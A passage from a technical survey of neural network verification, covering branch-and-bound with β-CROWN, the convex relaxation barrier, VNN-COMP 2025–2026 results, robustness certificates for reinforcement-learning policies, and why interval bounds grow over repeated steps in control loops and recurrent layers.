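The verifier can raise β until the bound is positive, which closes the case. Without the multipliers, it might keep splitting a case that contains no inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that bound propagation without split conditions is therefore incomplete, unless the verifier runs a separate, computationally intensive check for impossible cases.

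Wang and colleagues found that, on standard image-classification tests, branch and bound ran up to a thousand times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programming. As with α-CROWN, the best bound equals the linear programming bound when the hidden ranges are fixed and can be tighter otherwise. The tool α,β-CROWN is named after the α and β parameters.

### Choosing what to split

A split that doesn't tighten the bound still doubles the work below it. Ten such splits on every path multiply the number of cases by 1,024. The order of the splits therefore affects the amount of work, but not soundness.

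A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching takes a few of BaBSR's best candidates, computes the bounds after each of those splits, and keeps the best split. Each choice takes longer, but the search may need far fewer splits. Other researchers have trained graph neural networks to choose which neuron to split, and a bad prediction can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

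A ReLU can be split at zero, where the function bends, but curves such as x², sine and tanh have no such obvious point. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which lets the verifier choose where to split. GenBaB also covers operations with several inputs, such as products, and starts splitting only if ordinary linear bounds fail to prove the property.

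The square shows why the splitting point matters. Over an interval of width w, the straight line above x² is too high by at most w²/4, so from 0 to 2 the error is up to 1. Splitting at 0 changes nothing, because 0 is already the end of the interval, but splitting at 1 reduces the error to 1/4 on both sides. Halving again reduces it to 1/16. Unlike the error of a ReLU, this error never disappears completely, so a proof by splitting needs the property to hold with some margin. Sometimes the error is too small to matter, as in the cruise-control example, where the following car's speed starts between 30 and 30.2 and the error in the term 0.0001 · speed² is at most 0.000001.

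### The convex relaxation barrier

Splitting multiplies the number of cases, so it would be better to start from a tighter relaxation. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) investigated how much tighter the relaxation could be.

They considered all methods that replace each nonlinear operation separately with a convex region around its graph. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle used in linear programming, bounded by the upper line and the lower lines 0 and z. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all use regions at least as large, so for given hidden ranges none of them can give tighter bounds than a linear program.

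Another group of methods works with the dual problem, in which the verifier optimises multipliers instead of inputs and neuron values. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual of a relaxed problem has the same best bound as the relaxed problem itself. They also prove that the best bound from the dual of the exact, unrelaxed problem equals the best bound from the tightest separate relaxations, so starting from the exact network doesn't tighten the bound. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, polynomials and some kinds of max pooling.

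This kind of limit matters only if fast methods already come close to it and it falls well short of the network's true robustness. To test both, Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best bounds the relaxation allows for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, some trained ordinarily and others trained for robustness. These bounds were only slightly better than those from a fast dual method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. The smallest perturbation an attack needed to change the classification was 1.5 to 5 times the size that the best relaxation could certify.

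Some of that gap could come from the attack, which may miss the nearest adversarial example. But the relaxation also certified a much smaller share of images than an exact solver did, so the relaxation itself causes much of the gap.

The two-neuron network shows why no relaxation of this kind can succeed. At the input (1, 0), both neurons receive 1 and output 1. The points (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both lie on the ReLU's graph, and (1, 1.5) is three quarters of the way from the first to the second. Any convex region that contains the graph must also contain (1, 1.5), so it allows a neuron that receives 1 to output 1.5. This is true for both neurons, so any method that relaxes them separately must allow y = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.

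The two neurons can't both output 1.5, even when their outputs are averaged over several inputs. The first neuron's 1.5 is a weighted average of its outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the second's is a weighted average of its outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A relaxation can rule out the combination only if it constrains the neurons jointly.

### Joint relaxations and cutting planes

At the four corners of the input box, y is 2 when x₁ = 1 and 0 when x₁ = −1. The formula x₁ + 1 gives the same values there. Since y is a convex function, it can't rise above that formula anywhere between the corners. If h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two neurons,

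h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

Two separate upper lines gave the upper bound x₁ + 2. The joint inequality removes the entire error from the maximum without any splitting. It also gives an exact lower limit on the plant's next state, x₁ − 0.5(x₁ + 1) = 0.5x₁ − 0.5 ≥ −1, whereas the separate lines gave −1.5.

An inequality like this is a cutting plane, which cuts off part of the relaxation without excluding any real run of the network. The verifier can add it to bound propagation with a multiplier, much as β-CROWN adds a split condition. A multi-neuron relaxation computes such inequalities for groups of neurons. Choosing the groups is hard because a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and a group of k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off.

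Branch and bound can itself produce useful cuts. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that switch neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. If p₁ and p₂ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", any remaining counterexample must satisfy p₁ ≤ p₂. The verifier can add this inequality to every other open case, including cases that have not yet split either neuron. Such a cut may exclude inputs already shown to satisfy the property, but this is safe because the search is only for counterexamples. In α,β-CROWN, a component called BICCOS infers these cuts, and GCP-CROWN provides a more general method for adding cuts. NeuralSAT uses a related idea from logic solvers, which learn a new rule each time a combination of choices leads to a contradiction.

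In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which uses linear constraints to discard parts of a case that can't contain a counterexample and to narrow the ranges of hidden neurons. The team reports that Clip-and-Verify more than halved both the problem size and the running time on proofs that neural controllers are stable (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

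Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that needs more computation, is also not limited by the barrier, because it can relate neurons to one another. It often gives tight bounds but scales badly. Wang and colleagues stopped their branch and bound early and still certified more images than a leading semidefinite method, in about a thousandth of the time.

### The worst case

These improvements have a limit, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Salman and colleagues credit this result to the 2017 Reluplex paper and to Weng's group. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide in polynomial time, for every network, whether one exists.

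The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, the task is to set a number of true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list is true, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let the first output of the network, y₁, be 1 minus the sum of these neurons over all clauses. It reaches 1 only if no clause is false.

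Inputs such as 0.5 represent neither true nor false, so a second output, y₂, checks for them. For each variable x, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, and y₂ is the sum of these expressions. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier that always gave an answer could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

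In the worst case, branch and bound has to check every combination of active and inactive states for the unstable neurons. Thirty unstable neurons have about a billion combinations, and 100 have more than 10³⁰. Many of these may be impossible, especially if the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches between active and inactive along a straight line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. Later layers add more regions, but a controller with two inputs still usually has far fewer possible combinations than an image classifier with thousands.

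Particular instances of a problem can be tractable even when the problem is hard in the worst case. The competition includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools solved all 100 instances.

### VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026

The verification competition VNN-COMP has compared tools every year since 2020. Each benchmark is a collection of networks and properties with time limits. Benchmarks that get votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the rest form an extended track. All tools run on rented cloud computers of equal cost, and the time limits in each benchmark should add up to at most six hours.

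In the 2025 competition, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both tracks and solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. NeuralSAT came second on the regular track with 90%, and PyRAT third with 78%. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation, run on graphics cards inside branch and bound.

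The 2026 competition had 11 teams, 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN again won both tracks and solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. Several harder benchmarks moved from the extended to the regular track, so its slightly lower share doesn't mean it got worse. Vibecheck, a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 92%. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

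SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting if neither proves the property. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On one malware-detection benchmark the counts were close, at 120 and 121, but on the hardest image benchmarks SuperSimple proved nothing. The comparison isn't entirely fair to simple bounds, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and the creators of some benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could already solve.

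The networks in the competition range from 275 parameters to 138 million. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, as these results for α,β-CROWN in 2026 show:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 27 s | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 100% |
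| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 80% |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 80% |
| Classifiers trained for certification | not listed | 6 min | 63.3% |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 s | 61.5% |

The VGG-16 problems are manageable partly because some of them allow only a few pixels to change. For aircraft collision avoidance, verification times originally ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem.

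The traffic-sign result consists entirely of counterexamples, and no tool proved any of those 45 properties. The networks use a sign function, which jumps between −1 and 1, instead of ReLU.

The competition's benchmark of classifiers trained for certification is hard by design. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties of six such networks. About 5% of the runs (2,994) timed out, including 14% of those on one wide network. Kaulen then chose 60 properties for the benchmark, including 18 that had timed out. Training for certification makes networks much easier to certify on average, but some properties still take too long.

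On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The competition can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark already excluded problems where an attack could find one. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs were false, but NNV still won that benchmark under the main scoring rules. A second set of results, which allowed for small rounding differences when checking counterexamples, counted 19 wrong answers against NNV. In 2026, NNV claimed 93 proofs on the same benchmark. In the long term, the organisers want to require each tool to supply proofs that a separate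 program can check, as they already do for counterexamples.

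## Certifying a policy one decision at a time

The methods described so far can certify a single decision of a policy without any model of the plant. Suppose a policy in a car chooses between keeping its speed and braking. It observes the spare distance x₁ and the closing speed x₂, both rescaled, and it has the same two hidden neurons as the earlier example:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

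The network gives "keep" the score h₁ + h₂ and "brake" the score h₁ + 0.5, and the policy takes the action with the higher score. At the observation (1, 0.2) the scores are 2 and 1.7, so the car keeps its speed.

Now suppose each sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1. The score for "keep" then lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the score for "brake" between 1.5 and 1.9. These ranges overlap, so the verifier bounds the difference between the scores, as it does for a classifier. In the difference, h₁ cancels, leaving x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. The car therefore keeps its speed for any error within this limit. The same proof works for errors of up to 0.15. It must fail for errors of up to 0.2, because the observation (0.8, 0.4) makes the car brake.

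If the network instead outputs a continuous acceleration command, such as h₂ − 0.5, the verifier bounds the command. At (1, 0.2) the command is 0.3, and with sensor errors of up to 0.1 it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The verifier therefore certifies that these errors change the command by at most 0.2.

### Taking the action with the best worst case

A policy has to act even when the verifier can't certify its decision. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) introduced CARRL, a method that uses the bounds to choose the action. It works on policies trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The network scores each action with a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward if the policy takes that action now.

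A running policy receives only the perturbed observation, so the true state could be anywhere in a box around that observation. CARRL uses Fast-Lin to compute a lower bound on each action's Q-value over the whole box, and takes the action with the highest lower bound. It also computes a bound on how much worse this action can be than the best action for the true state. This bound is the highest upper bound on any action's Q-value minus the lower bound for the chosen action.

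In the car example with errors of up to 0.2, the score for "keep" is between 1.6 and 2.4, and the score for "brake" is between 1.3 and 2.1. CARRL chooses "keep" and certifies a loss of at most 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8. Bounding the difference between the two scores instead gives a loss of at most 0.1.

Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on Cartpole, a standard task where a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps. Without perturbations, the policy scored 200. An attack that shifted each of the four observed numbers by up to 0.075 cut the average to 105. CARRL restored it to 200 but increased the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds. In a second task, where a robot had to avoid a pedestrian, the researchers replaced Fast-Lin with full linear programming. For small errors, the robot chose the same action as with Fast-Lin more than 99% of the time. Assuming very large errors made CARRL so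 conservative that the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal.

The certificate is about the network's Q-values, which Everett and colleagues assume are correct after training. If the network overestimates the value of a dangerous action, CARRL can take it and still issue a good certificate. The certificate also assumes that the true sensor values lie within the box. For normally distributed sensor noise, they suggest a box of two standard deviations, which contains a sensor's true value about 95% of the time. But if errors are independent from step to step, the chance that a given sensor's true value stays within its box for all 200 steps is below 0.01%.

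### When certificates for single steps cover a whole run

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives the standard model of an attack on a policy's observations, the state-adversarial decision process. At each step, the attacker replaces the plant's true state s with another state from the perturbation set B(s) in the policy's input, and the policy chooses an action based on that state. The plant then moves to its next state from s, so the attacker can affect the plant only by changing the policy's actions.

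Certificates for single decisions together certify the whole run if the starting state is fixed, the plant is deterministic, the actions come from a finite list, and the attacker changes only observations. The verifier simulates the run once without an attack to get the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, then certifies the policy's action at each state.

The proof is by induction. The attacked run starts in the same state as the original, s₀. If it is in sₖ at step k, the policy sees some observation in B(sₖ), and the certificate for that step guarantees that it takes the original action. A deterministic plant then moves to the original next state, sₖ₊₁. The attacked run therefore matches the original at every step, so it earns the same reward and satisfies the same temporal properties. For 50 decisions this takes 50 certificates, and the plant can be a simulator without written equations. The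 attacker may also adapt to earlier steps, since each certificate covers every allowed observation. If the policy also reads earlier frames, the perturbation set has to include errors in all the frames it reads.

The paper reports how often this works for four Atari games when the attacker can change every pixel by one grey level out of 255. The networks were specially trained to be certifiable.

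| Game | Average reward, no attack | Average reward, attacked | Decisions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

The verifier certified no decisions by networks with ordinary training in any of the games, and in Pong the attack lowered their score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. A third group of networks, trained against simulated attacks, also kept a score of 21 in Pong under attack, but the verifier certified none of their decisions either. A low certification rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy is fragile. In RoadRunner, the attack did not reduce the reward.

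### Where the induction breaks

The fixed start is usually the first condition to fail. A certificate at sₖ covers observations near sₖ, but a run from a slightly different start passes through different states. Two cars whose speeds differ by 0.2 metres per second drift a metre apart in 5 seconds even if they take the same actions, and bounds on the state can grow much faster. Even for Pong, with every decision certified, the result holds only for the starts that the researchers tested.

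With continuous actions, the induction usually fails at the first step. In the example above, an observation error of 0.1 can change the acceleration command by 0.2. In the cruise-control plant, with 0.1 s steps, this changes the car's acceleration at the next step by up to 0.04. The car is then in a state that the verifier did not check. A gust of wind has the same effect, whatever the type of action.

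A single uncertified decision also means that the verifier can no longer follow just one run. If two actions are possible at some step, it has to simulate both and certify every later decision on both branches. With k uncertified steps in each run, there can be 2ᵏ runs, or mᵏ if m actions are possible at each of those steps. (The paper prints this formula with the letters swapped.) At BankHeist's rate of 98.4%, a run of 1,000 decisions has 16 uncertified ones, which gives up to 65,536 runs. At RoadRunner's rate, 100 decisions can already give more than 4 quadrillion. Some of these branches can't really happen and appear only because the bounds are loose. Each decision that a tighter bound certifies can halve the number of runs, so it makes sense to spend some time on branch and bound before simulating anything.

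The same paper also proves a general bound on the lost reward that avoids the counting. The loss is at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that the attacker can cause. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the total reward is at most 100, but the constant is about 19,800. The bound is then useful only if the attacker can shift the probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. For a deterministic policy, it is useless if the attacker can change even one decision, because that changes an action's probability from 0 to 1.

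A policy can also be perfectly robust without being very good. The paper gives a small example with three states and two actions, in which the best ordinary policy earns 100. An attacker who can disguise any state as any other reduces this to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and chooses each action by coin toss earns 50, with or without the attacker.

### Searching the tree of possible actions

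If only a few decisions are uncertified, exploring every branch is feasible. *CROP* does this with a search that starts from the unattacked run and gradually increases the perturbation size.

Instead of bound propagation, it uses randomized smoothing. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times and averages the resulting Q-values. Averages of this kind can't change quickly, which gives a certificate for any network. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the best action stays the same for all perturbations up to length

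r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. For q₁ = 0.7, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, r is about 0.014. Length here means the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this covers a change of three grey levels in one pixel. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by one grey level has a length of 0.33. More noise makes the averages smoother, but it also brings q₁ and q₂ closer together, so there is a best σ for each task.

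Applying the same formula to the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on gives the perturbation size at which each becomes possible. Suppose the original run earns 10 points, and the smallest perturbation that makes another action possible is 0.02, at step 5. Smaller perturbations can't change the run, so the certified reward is 10. At 0.02, a second action becomes possible at step 5. The search follows that branch to the end, and the branch earns, say, 7 points. The certified reward drops to 7, and the search continues with the next smallest size among all the states it has visited. If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch as soon as the branch has earned as much as the worst run found so far.

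The researchers applied this to policies from nine training methods, with a horizon of 200 steps for the Atari games Pong and Freeway and 10 steps for Cartpole, which gives a reward at every step. For some policies, the certified reward equalled the reward under a real attack over a wide range of perturbation sizes, so the bound could not have been better. In Pong, though, the search certified a reward above zero only for small perturbations. It takes exponential time in the worst case and needs a deterministic simulator that can return to earlier states. Each result applies to one starting state.

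Smoothing has its own drawbacks. The certificate covers only the smoothed policy, which in the experiments used 10,000 noisy copies of the observation for every decision. The certificate is also statistical, because each state's test had a 5% chance of error. With N states open to attack, the confidence in the whole result is 0.95ᴺ, which is 60% for 10 states and 0.6% for 100. Reducing each test's error rate to about 0.05% would give 95% confidence for 100 states, and would make the statistical margin only 1.6 times as wide.

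### Certifying the total reward directly

Many of a policy's decisions hardly matter. In Pong, for example, it makes little difference where the paddle moves while the ball is flying away from it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let individual actions change and certify only the result of the whole episode.

Their policy adds one fresh draw of noise to each observation and acts on the sum. Suppose that without an attacker it succeeds with probability p, where success can mean winning, or earning more than some threshold. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, which limits the combined length of all the perturbations, and can spend it at any time. Then

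probability of success under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

| Budget B | Guarantee if p = 90% | Guarantee if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 78% | 99.5% |
| σ | 61% | 98.2% |
| 2σ | 24% | 86% |

For a single image, this formula follows from comparing two normal distributions, one of which the attack has shifted. In an episode, the attacker can observe the noise and adapt, so the attacked observations no longer follow a shifted normal distribution. The proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. It then shows that no adaptive attacker can lower the guarantee further than one that uses its entire budget on the first number of the first observation, a case that again involves a single shifted normal distribution. *CROP* also has a bound based on noise over the whole episode, but that bound doesn't cover adaptive attackers.

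The result needs no certificate for any single step. The plant can be random, the start can be drawn from a fixed distribution, and actions can be continuous. One test task was Mountain Car, where the policy controls a continuous acceleration for up to 999 steps. To estimate p, the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate, and their results hold with 95% confidence. For tasks with a range of scores, they applied the formula to the whole distribution of total rewards to get a lower bound on the average total reward. In Pong and Cartpole, this bound was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under attack.

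For safety, this is a much weaker guarantee than the induction argument gives. It bounds probabilities over many episodes and doesn't guarantee that a particular run avoids a collision. In the table, a budget of σ turns a failure rate of 0.1% into one of up to 1.8%. The guarantee also weakens over long horizons. If the attacker can use 0.1σ at every step, the total budget is 0.1σ√T, which is σ after 100 steps and 2σ after 400. Kumar and colleagues certified a version of Pong that ends after the first point, usually about 100 steps, and report that the certificates don't scale to the full game. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because they construct a game in which an attacker achieves it exactly. Real games may be far less fragile. When they attacked their smoothed policies, the damage was much smaller than the certificates allowed, although the attack may have been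 weak.

### Developments up to 2026

Several later papers build on policy smoothing. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the lower bound on the average reward directly by solving an optimisation problem, which also allows other ways of measuring the attacker's budget. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) changes training so that the smoothed policy tolerates a larger budget.

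An average can hide rare disasters, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* replaces it with a measure that penalises variation. If total rewards are normally distributed, this measure equals

average + (β/2) · variance,

where β is negative for a cautious user. With β = −0.1, a policy that averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10 is worth 95, and one with the same average and a standard deviation of 30 is worth only 55. In the paper's experiments, training policies to be cautious generally raised the certified bounds, especially against large perturbations. Too much caution lowered them again. It helped even when the certificate was for the plain average.

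The state-adversarial decision process from 2020 is still used as a training setting, for example in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead starts from the lowest policy value the user will accept. It models sensors as random, with a given probability of each reading in each state, and finds how far those probabilities can be wrong before the policy's value could fall below that minimum. Allowing larger errors can only make the worst case worse, so a standard root-finding algorithm can locate the limit.

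## Why bounds grow over repeated steps

When certificates for single decisions are not enough, the verifier has to track a set of states from step to step. The computed set often grows even while the real one shrinks, because the verifier discards information about how the action depends on the state, encloses rotated sets in boxes, and replaces curved functions with straight lines.

### Lost dependence between state and action

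Suppose the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the plant and policy are

next x = x + u, u = −0.5x.

Substituting the policy into the plant gives next x = 0.5x, so the real range halves at every step.

Now suppose the verifier first bounds the action u between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds this range to the range of x to get −1.5 to 1.5. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, but at x = 1 the policy outputs −0.5. The next step starts from the wider range, so the computed width grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step.

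| Steps | Real half-width | Computed half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 3,325 |

Better control makes the overestimate worse. With u = −0.9x, the real range shrinks to a tenth of its width at each step, while the computed range nearly doubles.

Some early verifiers for closed loops worked roughly like this. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) call the result excessively conservative, because a policy would hardly ever choose both extremes at the same state. They instead substitute the policy's linear bounds into the plant's equations. In the example, both bounds are −0.5x, so the result is exact.

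Some of the width, however, reflects real uncertainty about the state. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1, the action can be off by 0.05, and each step changes the half-width from w to 0.5w + 0.05. The half-width settles at 0.1, and no verifier can prove a smaller limit.

### The wrapping effect

Keeping policy and plant together doesn't help with the next problem, which needs a state of at least two numbers. Consider the loop

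next h₁ = 0.6(h₁ + h₂), next h₂ = 0.6(h₂ − h₁),

or, as a matrix, U = 0.6 · [[1, 1], [−1, 1]]. Each step turns the state by 45 degrees and brings it 15% closer to the origin.

The two numbers start in the square where both lie between −1 and 1. One step moves the corner (1, 1) to (1.2, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, −1.2), which turns the square into a diamond and reduces its area from 4 to 2.88. But the smallest box around the diamond runs from −1.2 to 1.2 in both directions and has an area of 5.76. The next step starts from that box, including corners such as (1.2, 1.2) that no run can reach. After two steps, the box has a half-width of 1.44, while the real set has turned by 90 degrees and is again a square, with a half-width of 0.72.

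Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, add a small input to this loop, adapting an example from R. E. Moore's 1966 book on interval analysis. At each step, an input between −ε and ε enters, and half of it goes to each number. Starting from zero, the half-width w of the box becomes 1.2w + 0.5ε at every step, which adds up to

2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1)

after t steps. At t = 20 this is about 93ε, although the real states never get farther than 4.7ε from the origin. Reducing ε only delays the problem.

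### When boxes lose nothing

Xie and Alanwar also give the exact condition under which this doesn't happen. Let the loop be

hₜ = Tₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ, starting from h₀ = 0,

where each Tₜ is a known matrix and uₜ can be anything in a box with half-widths wₜ. They call boxes "exact in time" if computing the best box at each step always ends with the smallest box around the real reachable set. As before, |T| is T without its minus signs. An input from step s reaches step t through the matrices Tₛ₊₁ to Tₜ. In the step-by-step calculation, it contributes a half-width of |Tₜ| ··· |Tₛ₊₁| wₛ, while its real contribution is |Tₜ ··· Tₛ₊₁| wₛ. Boxes are therefore exact in time if and only if

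(|Tₜ| ··· |Tₛ₊₁| − |Tₜ ··· Tₛ₊₁|) wₛ = 0 for every t and every s ≤ t.

The difference comes from taking the absolute values of the entries before squaring U rather than after. The top left entry of U² is 0.36 · (1 − 1) = 0, because the two routes from h₁ back to h₁ cancel. Taking absolute values first makes that entry 0.36 · (1 + 1) = 0.72.

The condition holds whenever all the matrices are diagonal or have no negative entries. Some matrices with negative entries satisfy it too. For example, flipping the sign of the second coordinate makes every entry of 0.4 · [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] positive, so no terms can cancel.

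The cruise-control plant satisfies it if we ignore air drag. In steps of 0.1 s, a car's next position is position + 0.1 · speed, its next speed is speed + 0.1 · acceleration, and its next acceleration is 0.8 · acceleration + 0.2 · command. Nothing here is negative, so boxes are exact in time as long as the commands come from fixed ranges. But a policy has to push back when the car is too fast or too far along, which introduces minus signs. A simpler loop of this kind is

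next position = position + 0.1 · speed,
next speed = speed − 0.1 · (position + speed).

If both numbers start between −1 and 1, the position is within 0.18 of zero after 50 steps, but the step-by-step box only bounds it to within 23 of zero. The policy's equation is already part of the loop here, so wrapping alone causes the difference.

### Policies with memory

A policy can also contain its own loop if it has a recurrent layer, which carries memory from one observation to the next. Xie and Alanwar's condition distinguishes which common kinds of recurrent layer we can track with boxes.

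The test used small two-layer networks that classify film reviews. Each review came after up to 4,096 tokens (words) of unrelated licence text, and the numbers representing every token could change by a tiny amount. The loss of certainty predicted by interval bounds was then divided by an estimate of the loss that such changes can really cause, so a ratio of 1 would be perfect.

In Mamba, a language-model architecture with a fixed-size memory, each memory value follows its own equation, next h = a·h + u, with a between 0 and 1. The minGRU and one version of the S4D layer work the same way. The update matrices are diagonal and non-negative, so boxes stay exact from step to step, given the ranges of a and u at each step. But computing those ranges with intervals can make them much too wide. In ten ordinarily trained networks, the ratio was between 508 and 178,000. It hardly depended on length,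 changing by a factor of between 0.69 and 1.06 as the added text grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

Another version of S4D stores each memory value as a complex number, which every step turns by an angle θ and shrinks by a factor |λ|. A box around it grows by a factor of up to

|λ| · (|cos θ| + |sin θ|)

per step. At 45 degrees, boxes diverge unless |λ| is below 0.71, and even at 5 degrees it has to be below about 0.92. In the experiments, the ratio was around 10⁶⁵ for the review alone, and with 1,024 added tokens the bounds were nearly always too large for the computer to represent. Disks solve this problem, because a turned disk is still a disk. If each value has a single input and the turning doesn't depend on the text, the disk's radius is at most π/2, or about 1.57, times the real one, however long the text is. With disks instead of boxes, the same networks had ratios between 5,200 and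 6,200 at every length.

LSTMs and GRUs, the older gated networks, are harder to bound because the memory also controls the gates that update it. Xie and Alanwar construct a small LSTM whose memory reliably settles, yet its box ends up at least 0.94 wide for any nonzero input range. With inputs of at most 10⁻⁸, the memory values in 2,000 random runs stayed within about 4 · 10⁻⁸ of one another. The box took 90 steps to reach half its final width, so a short test would have missed the problem. In trained LSTMs and GRUs, the interval calculation typically expanded small errors by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per token, while the network itself shrank them. Intervals certified nothing about the effect of changing a token 128 or more positions back.

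All this assumes that the inputs don't depend on the memory. In a closed loop they do, because the memory affects the action and the action affects the next observation. A Mamba layer in a policy can therefore still be part of a loop in which wrapping makes the bounds grow.

### Certificates for inputs of any length

When boxes stay exact over repeated steps, a verifier can sometimes avoid computing each step. Suppose a memory value h becomes 0.9h + u at each step, where u lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If h starts between 9 and 11, it stays there, because 0.9 · 9 + 0.9 = 9 and 0.9 · 11 + 1.1 = 11. From any other start, it converges to this range. The range is an invariant, and the work of finding it doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

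Xie and Alanwar extend this to whole networks of Mamba-like layers that read a repeated passage, where each copy may contain different small changes. Their first certificate covers only the limit of infinitely many copies. In the example, the memory starts at 0 and is only about 4.1 after five steps, so the range from 9 to 11 does not apply to short texts. A second certificate covers every number of copies, including none, so its box must stretch at least from 0 to 11, which is much less informative. At changes of 10⁻⁸, the first certificate succeeded for 84 to 93.5% of reviews, depending on the network, and the second for at most 0.5%.

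Special training closed most of this gap for the minGRU networks. With synonym substitutions as the allowed changes, they kept 84% accuracy, and the second certificate covered 72% of reviews, less than three percentage points below the rate for the review alone. The researchers had also limited how long the memory could last, which makes certification easier. These networks had no detectable trace of a review 4,096 words after it. The same training worked less well for Mamba, where two of three runs ended below 78% accuracy.

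The training needed the bound for unlimited length because training on only 500 tokens can appear to improve robustness just by slowing the memory down. In Mamba and the minGRU, a memory value that fades slowly also takes in new input slowly, roughly as next h = a·h + (1 − a)·v. If v lies between −1 and 1, the half-width of the bound on h after k steps is 1 − aᵏ. After 500 steps, this is 0.99 for a = 0.99 but only 0.005 for a = 0.99999, although it approaches 1 in both cases as k grows.

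### Relaxation error

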